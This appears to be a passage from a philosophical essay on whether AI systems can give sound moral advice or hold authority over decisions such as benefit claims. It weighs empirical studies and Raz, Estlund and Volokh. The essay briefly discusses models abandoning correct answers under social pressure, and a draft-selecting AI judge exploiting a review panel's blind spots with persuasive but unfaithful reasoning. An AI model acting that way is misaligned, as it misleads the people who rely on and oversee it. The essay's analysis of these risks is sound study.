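Galatolo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proposals for artificial moral advisers. In the first, the system makes moral judgments for people, whose own moral abilities may then waste away. In the second, it helps people deliberate by setting out the considerations and reasoning about them with the user. The second kind is compatible with pessimism, because Hills does not object to advice that people assess for themselves. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues further that people can gain moral understanding through testimony if speaker and listener cooperate.

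Faithfulness matters less for this kind of adviser. If the officer can see for herself that a consideration is good, she doesn't need to know whether it produced the model's answer. The model could still mislead her by leaving out considerations on the other side.

An adviser's understanding does have indirect value, because the department can't easily check moral answers against outcomes and has to rely more on signs that the model responds to the right things. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs inside 14 models. They found distinct patterns of internal activity for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Strengthening or weakening these patterns shifted the models' moral outputs predictably. So the models have something like moral concepts, and these concepts affect what they write. But a model, like an officer,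 could have a concept of fairness and still misjudge an excuse.

### What high ratings show

People rate the moral advice of language models highly. In an experiment published by Danica Dillion and colleagues in 2025, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, on average, than advice from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column written by a philosopher. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether a person or GPT-4 had written each one. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure. When asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, perhaps because the model's answers seemed too good to have come from a person.

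These ratings are evidence that ordinary readers find the advice sensible and clear, and that a model can produce reasons they recognise as reasons. They also suggest that the model doesn't regularly give terrible moral advice, since most people can spot it. But Dillion and colleagues measured perceived expertise, which can differ from actual expertise just as perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that sophisticated language may affect how intelligent people think a model is. A fluent answer to a hard dilemma may therefore score well even if it gives too much weight to the wrong consideration, and the readers who most need advice are the least likely to notice the error.

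The comparison also covers only one columnist, who writes for newspaper readers as well as for the person with the problem. Doing slightly better than the column doesn't show that a model is better than moral philosophers in general, let alone that it would judge 10,000 late appeals consistently.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, a standard set of short moral questions, and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of the judges on 88% to 89% of items. On the 100 items about whether an excuse was reasonable, the models agreed with the majority on 88% to 94%.

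The researchers also asked what was wrong with the bad excuses, and the models' answers differed from the people's. In one item, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a road toll because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the excuse items, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

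People don't agree much about moral grounds either. When they picked principles, such as keeping promises or avoiding harm, to explain their verdicts on excuses, the average overlap between two people was only 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between a person and a model was barely lower, at 0.235. How they classified the excuses is better evidence that models differ from people, since two people agreed 63% of the time and a person and a model agreed 54% of the time. All the human judgments came from a pool of five people with similar Central European backgrounds, so even this gap might be different among other people.

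In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then added a detail. Most models shifted 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking the rule, and most shifted furthest when the detail spelled out the benefits. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the largest shift, about 12 points, came when the person in need was somebody close, such as a relative. Spelling out the benefits moved people by about eight points. A model might therefore match officers' judgments about routine excuses but give less weight than they would to the fact that the patient was Pritchard's father. A department should check for such a difference before relying on the model, though finding one would not prove the model wrong, since people can be too partial to their families.

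### Yielding to pressure

A good adviser should accept corrections without being talked out of right answers. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models, the strongest being GPT-4o, on questions with two possible answers. It then added a note claiming, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. On factual questions, the models gave up 32% of their right answers when the note favoured the wrong one, and corrected 40% of their wrong answers when it favoured the right one. On moral questions, the figures were 37.1% and 36.8%. Asking the models to reason first raised both moral figures to about 51%.

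Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions. But before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random batches, and we would expect it to abandon both equally often under pressure. The equal rates that Kim and Flanigan found may therefore show only that the models were guessing, or that something about the question format caused them to answer badly. The second explanation has some support, because newer models did much better on the similar items that Machidon and colleagues used.

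The amount of yielding is still a worry, whatever the direction. It ranged from 10% of right moral answers for one model to 68% for another. If the department's model were near the top of that range, a claimant who wrote that a welfare adviser had confirmed her excuse was reasonable might win, while another with the same excuse and no such sentence lost.

### Whether earlier tests underrated the models

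Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the influential test MoReBench made models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma in the test, and an automated judge checks how many of them a model's answer meets. Strong models scored about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody had asked philosophers to answer the same dilemmas, so there was no way to tell whether 60% was a poor score.

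They instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After two AI models checked and rewrote 44% of the criteria to make them more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

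The first result is good evidence that models can identify most of the considerations a philosopher would raise. The second is weaker evidence, because broader criteria are easier to meet and AI models did the rewriting. Neither test separates strong models from weak ones. A small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% of the philosophers' considerations. Either small models know nearly as much about ethics as large ones, or listing considerations is the easy part of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't test whether a final recommendation follows coherently from the considerations, which is what someone who defers to a model relies on.

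### A reasonable excuse for a late form

For Pritchard's late appeal, this evidence supports using a model to help the officer think more strongly than it supports trusting the model's verdict. The model would probably list the relevant considerations, perhaps including some that a tired officer would miss. The officer could then judge for herself whether two weeks at a bedside excuse a nine-day delay. That would satisfy Hills, and it would add little risk for Pritchard if the officer is a reasonably good judge.

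If she isn't, Enoch's argument applies. Suppose an audit found that she rejected nearly every excuse involving family care, and that panels of experienced colleagues overturned most of those decisions. The department should not let her keep deciding alone just so she can exercise her moral understanding. If the model had agreed with the panels much more often than she had, the department might tell her to follow it. Agreement with a panel is better evidence here than it would be for a purely moral question, because "reasonable excuse" is also a legal standard, and applying it properly includes treating similar claimants alike.

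The department would still have to check the model's grounds, since agreement on common cases is weak evidence of agreement on rare ones. For example, a man might have missed the deadline because he was in prison for theft. A model that tends to class excuses as morally wrong when the issue is their relevance might reject his because stealing is wrong. Engineers could test for this by replacing the prison with a hospital and seeing whether the answer changed.

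But a change would not prove the model had made a mistake. Some people think a man in prison through his own fault has a weaker excuse than a patient, while others think all that matters is whether he could have sent the form. Sliwa's point about controversy applies to an officer who simply accepts the model's answer to that question. Another company's model might give the opposite answer, and she would have no good reason to prefer the one her department happened to buy.

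## Whether better decisions are enough to make them binding

A department that finds its model more accurate than its officers has a good reason to tell them to follow it. It is less clear that accuracy also gives the model's results practical authority, so that they settle what Joan Pritchard gets. Joseph Raz's theory of authority comes closest to supporting that claim. Raz called it the "service conception" because, on this theory, the role of authorities is to serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

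### The service conception

The theory has four main parts, which Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out:

- The dependence thesis: authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct and that bear on what those people should do.
- The normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
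- The pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh, instead of joining them.
- The independence condition: the matter must be one on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator who should pay for a fallen fence. Once she has ruled, the loser can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the fence was old, since the arbitrator has already weighed that. Raz says the ruling gives the loser an "exclusionary" reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It overrides those reasons because of the kind of reason it is, rather than its weight, but only within its scope. If the arbitrator took a bribe, the loser can still object to that, because it wasn't one of the considerations the neighbours asked her to weigh.

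Placani illustrates the independence condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members who don't care about the toys lose nothing by letting the board decide. Choosing a husband is different, because most people would want to choose for themselves even if a matchmaker had a better record. Deciding strangers' benefit claims seems more like the marina case, since an officer has no stake in making those decisions herself.

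None of the four parts mentions whether the authority understands anything. The normal justification thesis compares results, so an opaque model could satisfy it. The dependence thesis comes closest to requiring understanding, but it concerns the reasons behind a directive, not whether anyone understands them. A printed checklist satisfies it if the checklist's author chose questions about walking, while the scoring model fails it when it marks Pritchard down for driving to work.

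Raz added in a 1985 essay that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they should behave. A bare score of 31 would probably fail this test, but a letter that the department sends as its own view would pass, even if nobody there had formed that view before the model wrote it.

### A thousand claims

Suppose an officer may follow a system on 1,000 claims. On her own she would decide 850 correctly, and the system would decide 930. But 100 of the claims are unusual, perhaps because the claimant has good days and bad days. The system would decide only 60 of these correctly, and the officer would decide 85.

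| Who decides | 900 ordinary claims | 100 unusual claims | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides all | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| System decides all | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| System decides ordinary claims, officer decides unusual ones | 870 | 85 | 955 |

By Raz's test, the system has authority over the officer for ordinary claims but not unusual ones. Raz accepted that authority is piecemeal in this way. In his example, a pharmacologist has little reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe, but she should defer to it about things she knows less well.

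Like the doctor who overrides a diagnostic system, the officer has to know when to step in. She reaches 955 correct decisions only if she picks out every unusual claim. Suppose she takes back 100 claims, but only half of them are unusual. She gains 12.5 correct decisions on the unusual ones and loses about six on the rest, for a total of about 937. To do better than the system alone, she needs nearly a third of the claims she takes back to be unusual.

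### Knowing when to follow

Raz held that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, because otherwise it can't help them. Placani doubts that they can know this, for three reasons. One is that meeting Raz's test may show only that people should act as if the authority were legitimate, not that it is. This seems a small problem for an officer who has to pay or withhold the money whatever she believes about its legitimacy.

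Placani also argues that people may have no way to compare the value of acting on the right reasons with the value of deciding for themselves. This difficulty matters little to the officer but could matter a great deal to a patient. A model might be slightly better than she is at predicting which treatment she would later be glad she had, but it is hard to say how much better it would have to be before she should let it choose.

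The last problem is vagueness about what the right reasons require. The figure of 930 depends on somebody knowing the right answer to all 1,000 claims. That is realistic if the only question is how far people can walk, but less so if officers must also judge whether an excuse for a late form was reasonable.

*Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) raises a deeper objection. In Quigley's example, a government reasonably divides the country into districts during a pandemic and bans travel between them. A woman has a relative a few streets away, in another district, who is ill and without proper care. She is no expert on pandemics, and the boundary had to go somewhere, but she plainly has good reason to cross it. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise", meaning that a person without special training happens to know something important about one application of a rule.

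Because accidental expertise can arise anywhere, nobody can list in advance all the cases in which an authority's directives don't deserve obedience. People would have to think about each case to find out whether to defer, which exclusionary reasons were supposed to spare them. Quigley would therefore replace pre-emption with a habit of obedience. People would usually obey without deliberating, but would stop and think when they noticed certain warning signs.

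An officer has accidental expertise when she knows that a page jammed in the scanner or that Pritchard had a painkilling injection before her clinic walk. Quigley's objection is weaker if the department can list most of the warning signs. Checking a file for a missing page or a fluctuating condition takes a minute, much less than deciding the claim. The officer could then treat the system's result as pre-emptive whenever the check found nothing. A habit with warning signs seems the better model for oddities that are not on the list.

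Quigley accepts that habits make people miss some good reasons. In the travel example, the person with the habit bears some of the consequences herself, but when an officer who has got used to agreeing with the system misses a warning sign, the claimant bears them.

### What accuracy gives the claimant

Normal justification depends on how well people comply with the reasons that apply to them, and different reasons apply to the officer and to Pritchard. The officer's job gives her reason to pay the people who meet the legal test and nobody else. If the system helps her do that, the theory explains why she should follow it.

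Pritchard has reason to claim the money if she qualifies and not to claim it if she doesn't. She knows how far she can walk on most days, so unless she has misunderstood the test, she would probably do worse by trusting a system that is right 93% of the time than by judging for herself.

Raz could reply that Pritchard has other reasons to accept that the department's decision stands until she wins an appeal. Claimants shouldn't be judges in their own cases, and everyone benefits from a scheme that settles claims instead of leaving them in dispute indefinitely. These are good reasons, but they would apply just as well if an officer with an 85% record had made the decision, so they don't come from the system's greater accuracy. They also give her no reason to accept a refusal from a private insurer with a better model. The philosopher David Estlund objects more generally that knowing better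 doesn't give anyone authority over others.

A lower average error rate can also hide a loss for some claimants. If the department lets the system decide every claim, total mistakes fall from 150 to 70. But 40 of those 70 are among the 100 unusual claims, where the officer would have made only 15. A claimant with good days and bad days therefore faces a 40% risk of a wrong decision instead of 15%, so that the department can make fewer mistakes on everyone else's claims.

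### Judging the opinion and not the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) similarly focuses on results and would assess AI judges by their opinions alone, just as we would use a reliable diagnostic program whether or not we called it intelligent. He imagines two designs. Judge Hal applies legal rules supplied by programmers. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedents. If Robby's opinions are better, Volokh would choose Robby, even though only Hal follows rules in the ordinary sense.

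He proposes finding out which opinions are better with a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and ten average human performers might each do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts would then assess the work without knowing who did it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, because that is who it would replace. A program meant for a seat on the Supreme Court would be compared with the experienced appeal judges who usually get the job.

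For questions of law, Volokh's test is whether each opinion persuades the panel, perhaps of retired judges, that its result is right. He prefers this to asking whether the opinion is correct, because lawyers disagree about what correctness is, and a panelist who is persuaded has already applied her own view of it. He thinks it would make little sense to call a judge bad at judging if she keeps convincing you that she is right.

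On this approach, an AI judge needs little more than the ability to write good legal arguments. It writes the best opinion it can for each possible result, then issues the most persuasive one. This was speculation in 2019, but *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a lawyer's test that made it look much more realistic. In 2025, Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court, and had it answer the justices' actual questions. Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

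An opinion chosen for its persuasiveness may not explain how the system reached its result. Volokh accepts this, but answers the charge of insincerity by arguing that human judges often don't know why they believed one witness over another. They react, then look for a persuasive explanation. We rightly condemn judges who rule a certain way to get re-elected, but a program has no career to advance.

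This is a good reply to the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't address unstated bad reasons. If the remark about driving had decided Pritchard's claim, a panel reading a persuasive opinion about the clinic walk wouldn't know. Testers would have to submit the same file with and without the remark to find out. That is still a test of outputs, so Volokh could adopt it, and he does want separate tests for prejudice. But a panel that reads one opinion per case can't make this comparison.

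### Whether persuasion measures correctness

How persuasive an opinion is depends on its writer's skill as well as the merits of the case. Suppose a system writes one opinion allowing a claim and another refusing it. A separate group of 100 retired judges reads each opinion, and 80 in each group are persuaded. Only one outcome can be correct, so 80 experienced judges have accepted the wrong one. If the system were scored by the share of judges it persuaded, it would have received 80% whichever opinion it issued.

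Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation well, and asks what more we could want than their agreement. We could at least want them to see both opinions and the whole file. Otherwise, they might accept a refusal based on the clinic walk because the opinion didn't mention the injection.

The way Volokh's system chooses its opinions makes this worse. If it drafts many opinions and issues the one that a program rates as most persuasive, it will tend to favour drafts that exploit the panel's blind spots. Human lawyers also exploit blind spots, but they can't test 10,000 drafts before choosing one.

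A small test could also miss the cases in which the system does badly. If one claim in ten is unusual, ten randomly chosen claims will include no unusual ones about 35% of the time. Volokh uses ten only as an illustration, though, and a larger test with plenty of unusual claims would solve this problem.

For findings of fact, Volokh proposes a test of accuracy rather than persuasion. He would show the AI and some human judges recordings of witnesses in cases where the testers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later, and count the correct answers. This test is more relevant to Pritchard's claim, which depends mainly on how far she can walk. Volokh admits that cases with conclusive evidence aren't typical, but argues that an AI that does well on them deserves as much confidence in other cases as a human with the same results.

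### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, compared a language model with real judges differently, by testing whether it responded to the law and ignored legally irrelevant factors. Their experiment, with results first posted in January 2025, repeated one that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students.

All participants decided the same appeal, which closely followed a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The question was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Half the participants got a precedent that didn't require this proof, which supported the conviction, and the others got one that did, which supported reversal.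 The researchers also made the general either sympathetic, by saying he regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, or unsympathetic, by saying he mocked the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. These are the shares that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences they report:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
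|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic general. Sympathy had no significant effect on the decisions of GPT-4o or the students, but precedent did affect them. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent "formalist", a judge who applies the law and ignores everything else.

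That is a little generous, because GPT-4o still upheld 76% of convictions when the precedent favoured reversing them, compared with 60% for the students. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased towards upholding lower courts, and the precedents were not strictly binding. The judges' results are also uncertain, because an average of only about eight judges saw each version.

The written reasons support part of Volokh's reply on sincerity. Sympathy affected the judges' rulings, but none of them mentioned it. Three even gave reasons for the opposite ruling, perhaps because they had only an hour. GPT-4o never did this. But a panel that read only the judges' opinions could not have found out that sympathy had affected the rulings.

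Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions and 17 in the fourth. So if GPT-4o decided cases by predicting what judges would do, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's syntax monster does, its predictions were rather poor.

Posner and Saran reran the experiment with other models, some of which could read the full trial judgment of about 164,000 words instead of a summary. In 12 of 14 reruns, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. They take this as a sign that the models judge worse than professionals do, because few people think students make better judges. Posner asked an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

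The argument is weaker than it sounds. If experienced surgeons did worse than students on an anatomy exam, we would still want the surgeons to operate, but we wouldn't conclude that the students' answers were wrong. Judges may be better than students at managing trials or assessing witnesses, but this experiment tested neither skill. We would need a separate argument to show that a general's later regret should affect whether he is guilty of aiding war crimes.

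### A car accident between two states

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the comparison with a more ordinary case and a newer model. A passenger suffers terrible injuries in a car accident, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law would limit her recovery for these losses to $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full amount. The accident happened in one of these states, and she and the driver both lived in the other.

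In some versions, the case is in a Wyoming court, which must use the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, it is in a South Dakota court, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed the original experiment, took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic.

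GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 90% and two weaker models scored 50%. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges this time. They seem to have disliked the limit on damages, since 31% of them applied it when the law required 46% to.

Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the expected answer was a mistake, so the gap of 48 percentage points may overstate GPT-5's advantage over the judges. The South Dakota standard lists several relevant connections, including the place of the injury. One judge chose Kansas partly because the rental car came from there and the passenger was treated there, which is a respectable argument. If we exclude the South Dakota versions and average the four Wyoming versions equally, the judges followed the law about 77% of the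 time, and GPT-5's lead falls to 23 points, less than half the original gap.

In one Wyoming version, where the rule required the limit and the passenger was the more sympathetic party, only a third of the judges applied the limit. Some may have misread the file, and others may have refused to apply a limit they thought unjust. The Kansas Supreme Court struck the limit down as unconstitutional in 2019, after the judges had taken part. That ruling doesn't make their answers correct under the earlier law, but it suggests that their discomfort had something to do with justice. Posner and Saran think the law may sometimes need judges who bend it for such reasons, in which case always following the law would be a fault.

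Even the perfect score covers only eight versions of one case. Posner and Saran acknowledge that running one model 200 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 200 judges.

### Choosing a yardstick

A judge's accuracy is easiest to measure when the judge has to predict one outcome that people can later observe. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* discusses an example, a 2018 study of New York bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. The judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Few legal questions are this simple, so researchers often compare AI systems with human judges instead.

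*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with judges on criminal sentencing. Nobody knew the correct sentence, so the paper measured how far each sentence was from the judges' average. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, and the paper infers that the models were also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

A sentence closer to the judges' average is not necessarily a better one. Suppose five judges give sentences of two, three, four, five and six years, and a model gives four and a half. The judges' average is four years, so the model is half a year from it, while the judges are 1.2 years from it on average. But if the right sentence was two years, the model is wrong by two and a half years and the judges by an average of two. A model can score well on this measure by agreeing with the judges even when they share a mistake.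 The result does show that the models would treat similar offenders more alike, which has some value in itself.

Consistency has the same limitation. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised people on whether to break a contract for a better deal when they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. Both models were very consistent, but they can't both have given good advice.

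Other researchers find that models aren't even reliably consistent. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that models' interpretations of legal language are unstable and differ from people's. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. The results on the car accident suggest that newer models may be much more consistent when a case includes clear legal materials, but a court would need to check this for each kind of question.

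*LLMS on TRIAL* measures inconsistency, bias and unevenly distributed errors separately, using 177,100 sets of case facts. A benefits department would also need separate measures, because one overall score can't show that a system does badly on fluctuating conditions. It could ask specialists to observe several hundred claimants for a few weeks, including many with unusual conditions, and then give those claimants' files to both the system and officers. It could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as how a claimant gets to work, and see whether the results changed. Several panels could independently decide questions such as whether an excuse was reasonable, and the department could count an answer as wrong only if nearly all of them rejected it.

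The panels would still split evenly on some cases, and no test could show that the system decided those better than an officer would. Posner said in the lecture that in a close case he would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

If a system did better than officers on all these tests, the department would have an excellent reason to use it. Even Volokh doesn't think that would be enough to make it a judge. He argues that most American courts would first need a constitutional amendment, which requires broad support, and suggests that AI systems start with private arbitration, where both sides can agree to use one. The system's record would be a reason for voters or the parties to give it the power to decide, but it wouldn't have that power until they did.

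## Whether consent, acceptance or a democratic mandate can supply the authority

Suppose the department's next model judges 990 of every 1,000 claimants correctly, officers judge 850 correctly, and nobody who has seen the results disputes them. Joan Pritchard could still ask what gives the model's outputs any authority over her claim. Defenders of such systems often point to something besides accuracy, such as the claimant's agreement, an Act of Parliament or public approval.

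### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks of the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know far better than her patient whether to operate, but on Estlund's view her right to do so comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. He objects to putting them in charge because others can reasonably doubt that they are the ones who know. He therefore requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. The view that one's own race has a right to rule the others doesn't qualify, so someone who holds it can't defeat a justification by rejecting it. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund says that even if the pope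 had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

This is a good argument against rule by philosophers, but a weaker one against the department's model. If specialists watched 1,000 claimants walk and published the results, it is hard to see what qualified point of view would reject them. But the agreement would only cover how far people can walk. Claimants and taxpayers could still reasonably disagree about where to set the threshold, and nobody is an undisputed expert on that.

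Even when accuracy is undisputed, something else has to determine whose result counts. Suppose a private insurer builds a model that is also right about 990 of the same 1,000 claimants but wrong about a different ten. The two models then disagree about 20 claimants. If accuracy alone gave results authority, both results would bind in all 20 cases, and each of those claimants would be both entitled and not entitled to the money.

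Estlund gives accuracy a smaller role. He thinks a procedure needs some tendency to get things right, which people with different outlooks must be able to recognise, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one available. A jailer must keep a convicted defendant locked up even if the jury got it wrong, but Estlund doubts that verdicts would have this force if trials were no better than chance at identifying the guilty. He thinks the same about elections, since a coin toss between the candidates would be just as fair and much cheaper.

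### The instrumentalist reply

Stone and Mittelstadt cite Richard Arneson, who defends a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy. On this account, an arrangement of power is legitimate if no feasible alternative would achieve better results. Nobody has a basic right to a share of power over others, so voters and officials need the same justification as a machine does. Instrumentalists can also deal with the insurer's model. Two rival deciders would cause chaos, so people should treat the established one as binding, and the department should buy the insurer's model if it is better.

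This reply is strong in Pritchard's case, because she never consented to the officer's power either. If the department keeps its officers in charge, it makes 150 mistakes per 1,000 claims instead of ten. Anyone who prefers that has to explain to the additional 140 people whose claims are wrongly decided what they got in return.

In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses a related reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan argues that incompetence can disqualify people from having power, so he doesn't need to claim that expertise entitles anyone to it. His argument might show that a department should stop letting bad officers decide alone, but it wouldn't show who should replace them.

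Instrumentalists also have to count all the results, and a less accurate decider may sometimes do better overall. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that the feasible options may depend on which procedure people use. An officer who is unsure about the clinic walk can phone Pritchard and ask whether she had taken a painkiller, whereas the model can only pay or refuse. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can only be a remedy for the unreliability of the people who obey, and that the remedy fails if obeying exposes them to much the same problems. For instance, officers who can't recognise a fluctuating condition may also fail to recognise the claims that the model handles badly.

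### The right to decide and the quality of decisions

Stone and Mittelstadt reject instrumentalism. In one of their examples, you are an excellent investor and your friend spends impulsively. You would manage her money better, but that doesn't entitle you to take it over. The example is less useful for benefit claims, because the friend would lose control of her own affairs, whereas Pritchard was never going to decide her own claim.

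Their more general argument uses Lazar's distinction between who exercises power, how they exercise it and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone exercises power, so they can't explain why that person or body has it. The argument, like Lazar's, allows exceptions when the stakes are high. Apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but preventing murder was a good enough reason for it to enforce its law against murder.

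Stone and Mittelstadt think that researchers on automated decisions often confuse these questions. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, for example, argue that automation undermines the legitimacy of government agencies. Agencies have their powers because they are supposed to be expert and efficient, but officials often don't understand the software, and it makes many errors. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan treat legitimacy as whether it is fair to deploy a system at all, but they also argue that a system's limited accuracy can undermine its legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that a company could fix such faults and conclude that it had earned the right to decide.

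The company would be making a mistake, but its critics needn't make the same one. Errors could undermine an agency's right to decide even though accuracy could never create that right, just as a driver can lose her licence for bad eyesight but can't get one merely by having good eyesight. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and colleagues, at least, treat accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy.

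They also accept that many automated decisions need no new authorisation. A company with the right to hire people keeps that right when it buys software. The software needs a new justification only when it changes who has power over whom, or what that power is. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess the risk posed by defendants. It gave Northpointe, the company behind it, an influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. A software company would gain similar influence over Pritchard if it rather than the department chose the threshold of 40.

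### Consent to an automated decision

Consent could transfer a right to decide, as it does between patient and doctor, but only if it is informed and voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent to automated decisions usually meets either condition. People often don't know that a company is using a system, so they can't consent to it. Even if the company told them everything, many couldn't follow how the system works.

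Consent to a model doesn't seem to require understanding how it works. Few patients know how an anaesthetic works, but they can consent to one if they know the risks. A claimant could likewise consent to a model if she knew how often it was wrong, what information it used and how to challenge it.

The lack of alternatives is harder to fix. A defendant whose court uses a risk-assessment tool can't take his case to another court, and the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so their consent is less likely to be valid. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent suits low-stakes decisions best. Pritchard needs the money, and only one department pays it. Ticking a box to agree to automated assessment would mean little unless she could leave it blank and have an officer assess her case without a much longer wait.

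An applicant does not consent just by applying. Estlund rejects John Locke's view that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits, because they could then consent without realising it, and the purpose of requiring consent is to let people choose.

Estlund's own theory makes refusal less powerful. He suggests that some refusals may be void, just as threats can make consent void. If a flight attendant takes charge of the injured after a crash and a passenger wrongly refuses to help, Estlund thinks the passenger is under her authority anyway. This is known as normative consent. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that if the idea worked, it would bind people to the procedures that best found the right answer, not to democratic ones. That would favour an accurate model. But the paper also notes that some citizens could reject such a procedure from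 a qualified point of view. It also isn't obvious that Pritchard would be wrong to ask for an officer.

### The AI arbitrator

Consent is much more plausible when two businesses choose a private arbitrator to settle a dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced that businesses could now use an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards, which are arbitrators' binding decisions. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator* (2025).

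Both parties must opt in, and otherwise the case goes through ordinary arbitration. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The system sets out the case as a whole, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment.
3. The system analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit its list of issues and give feedback on the analysis.
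4. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and issues it.

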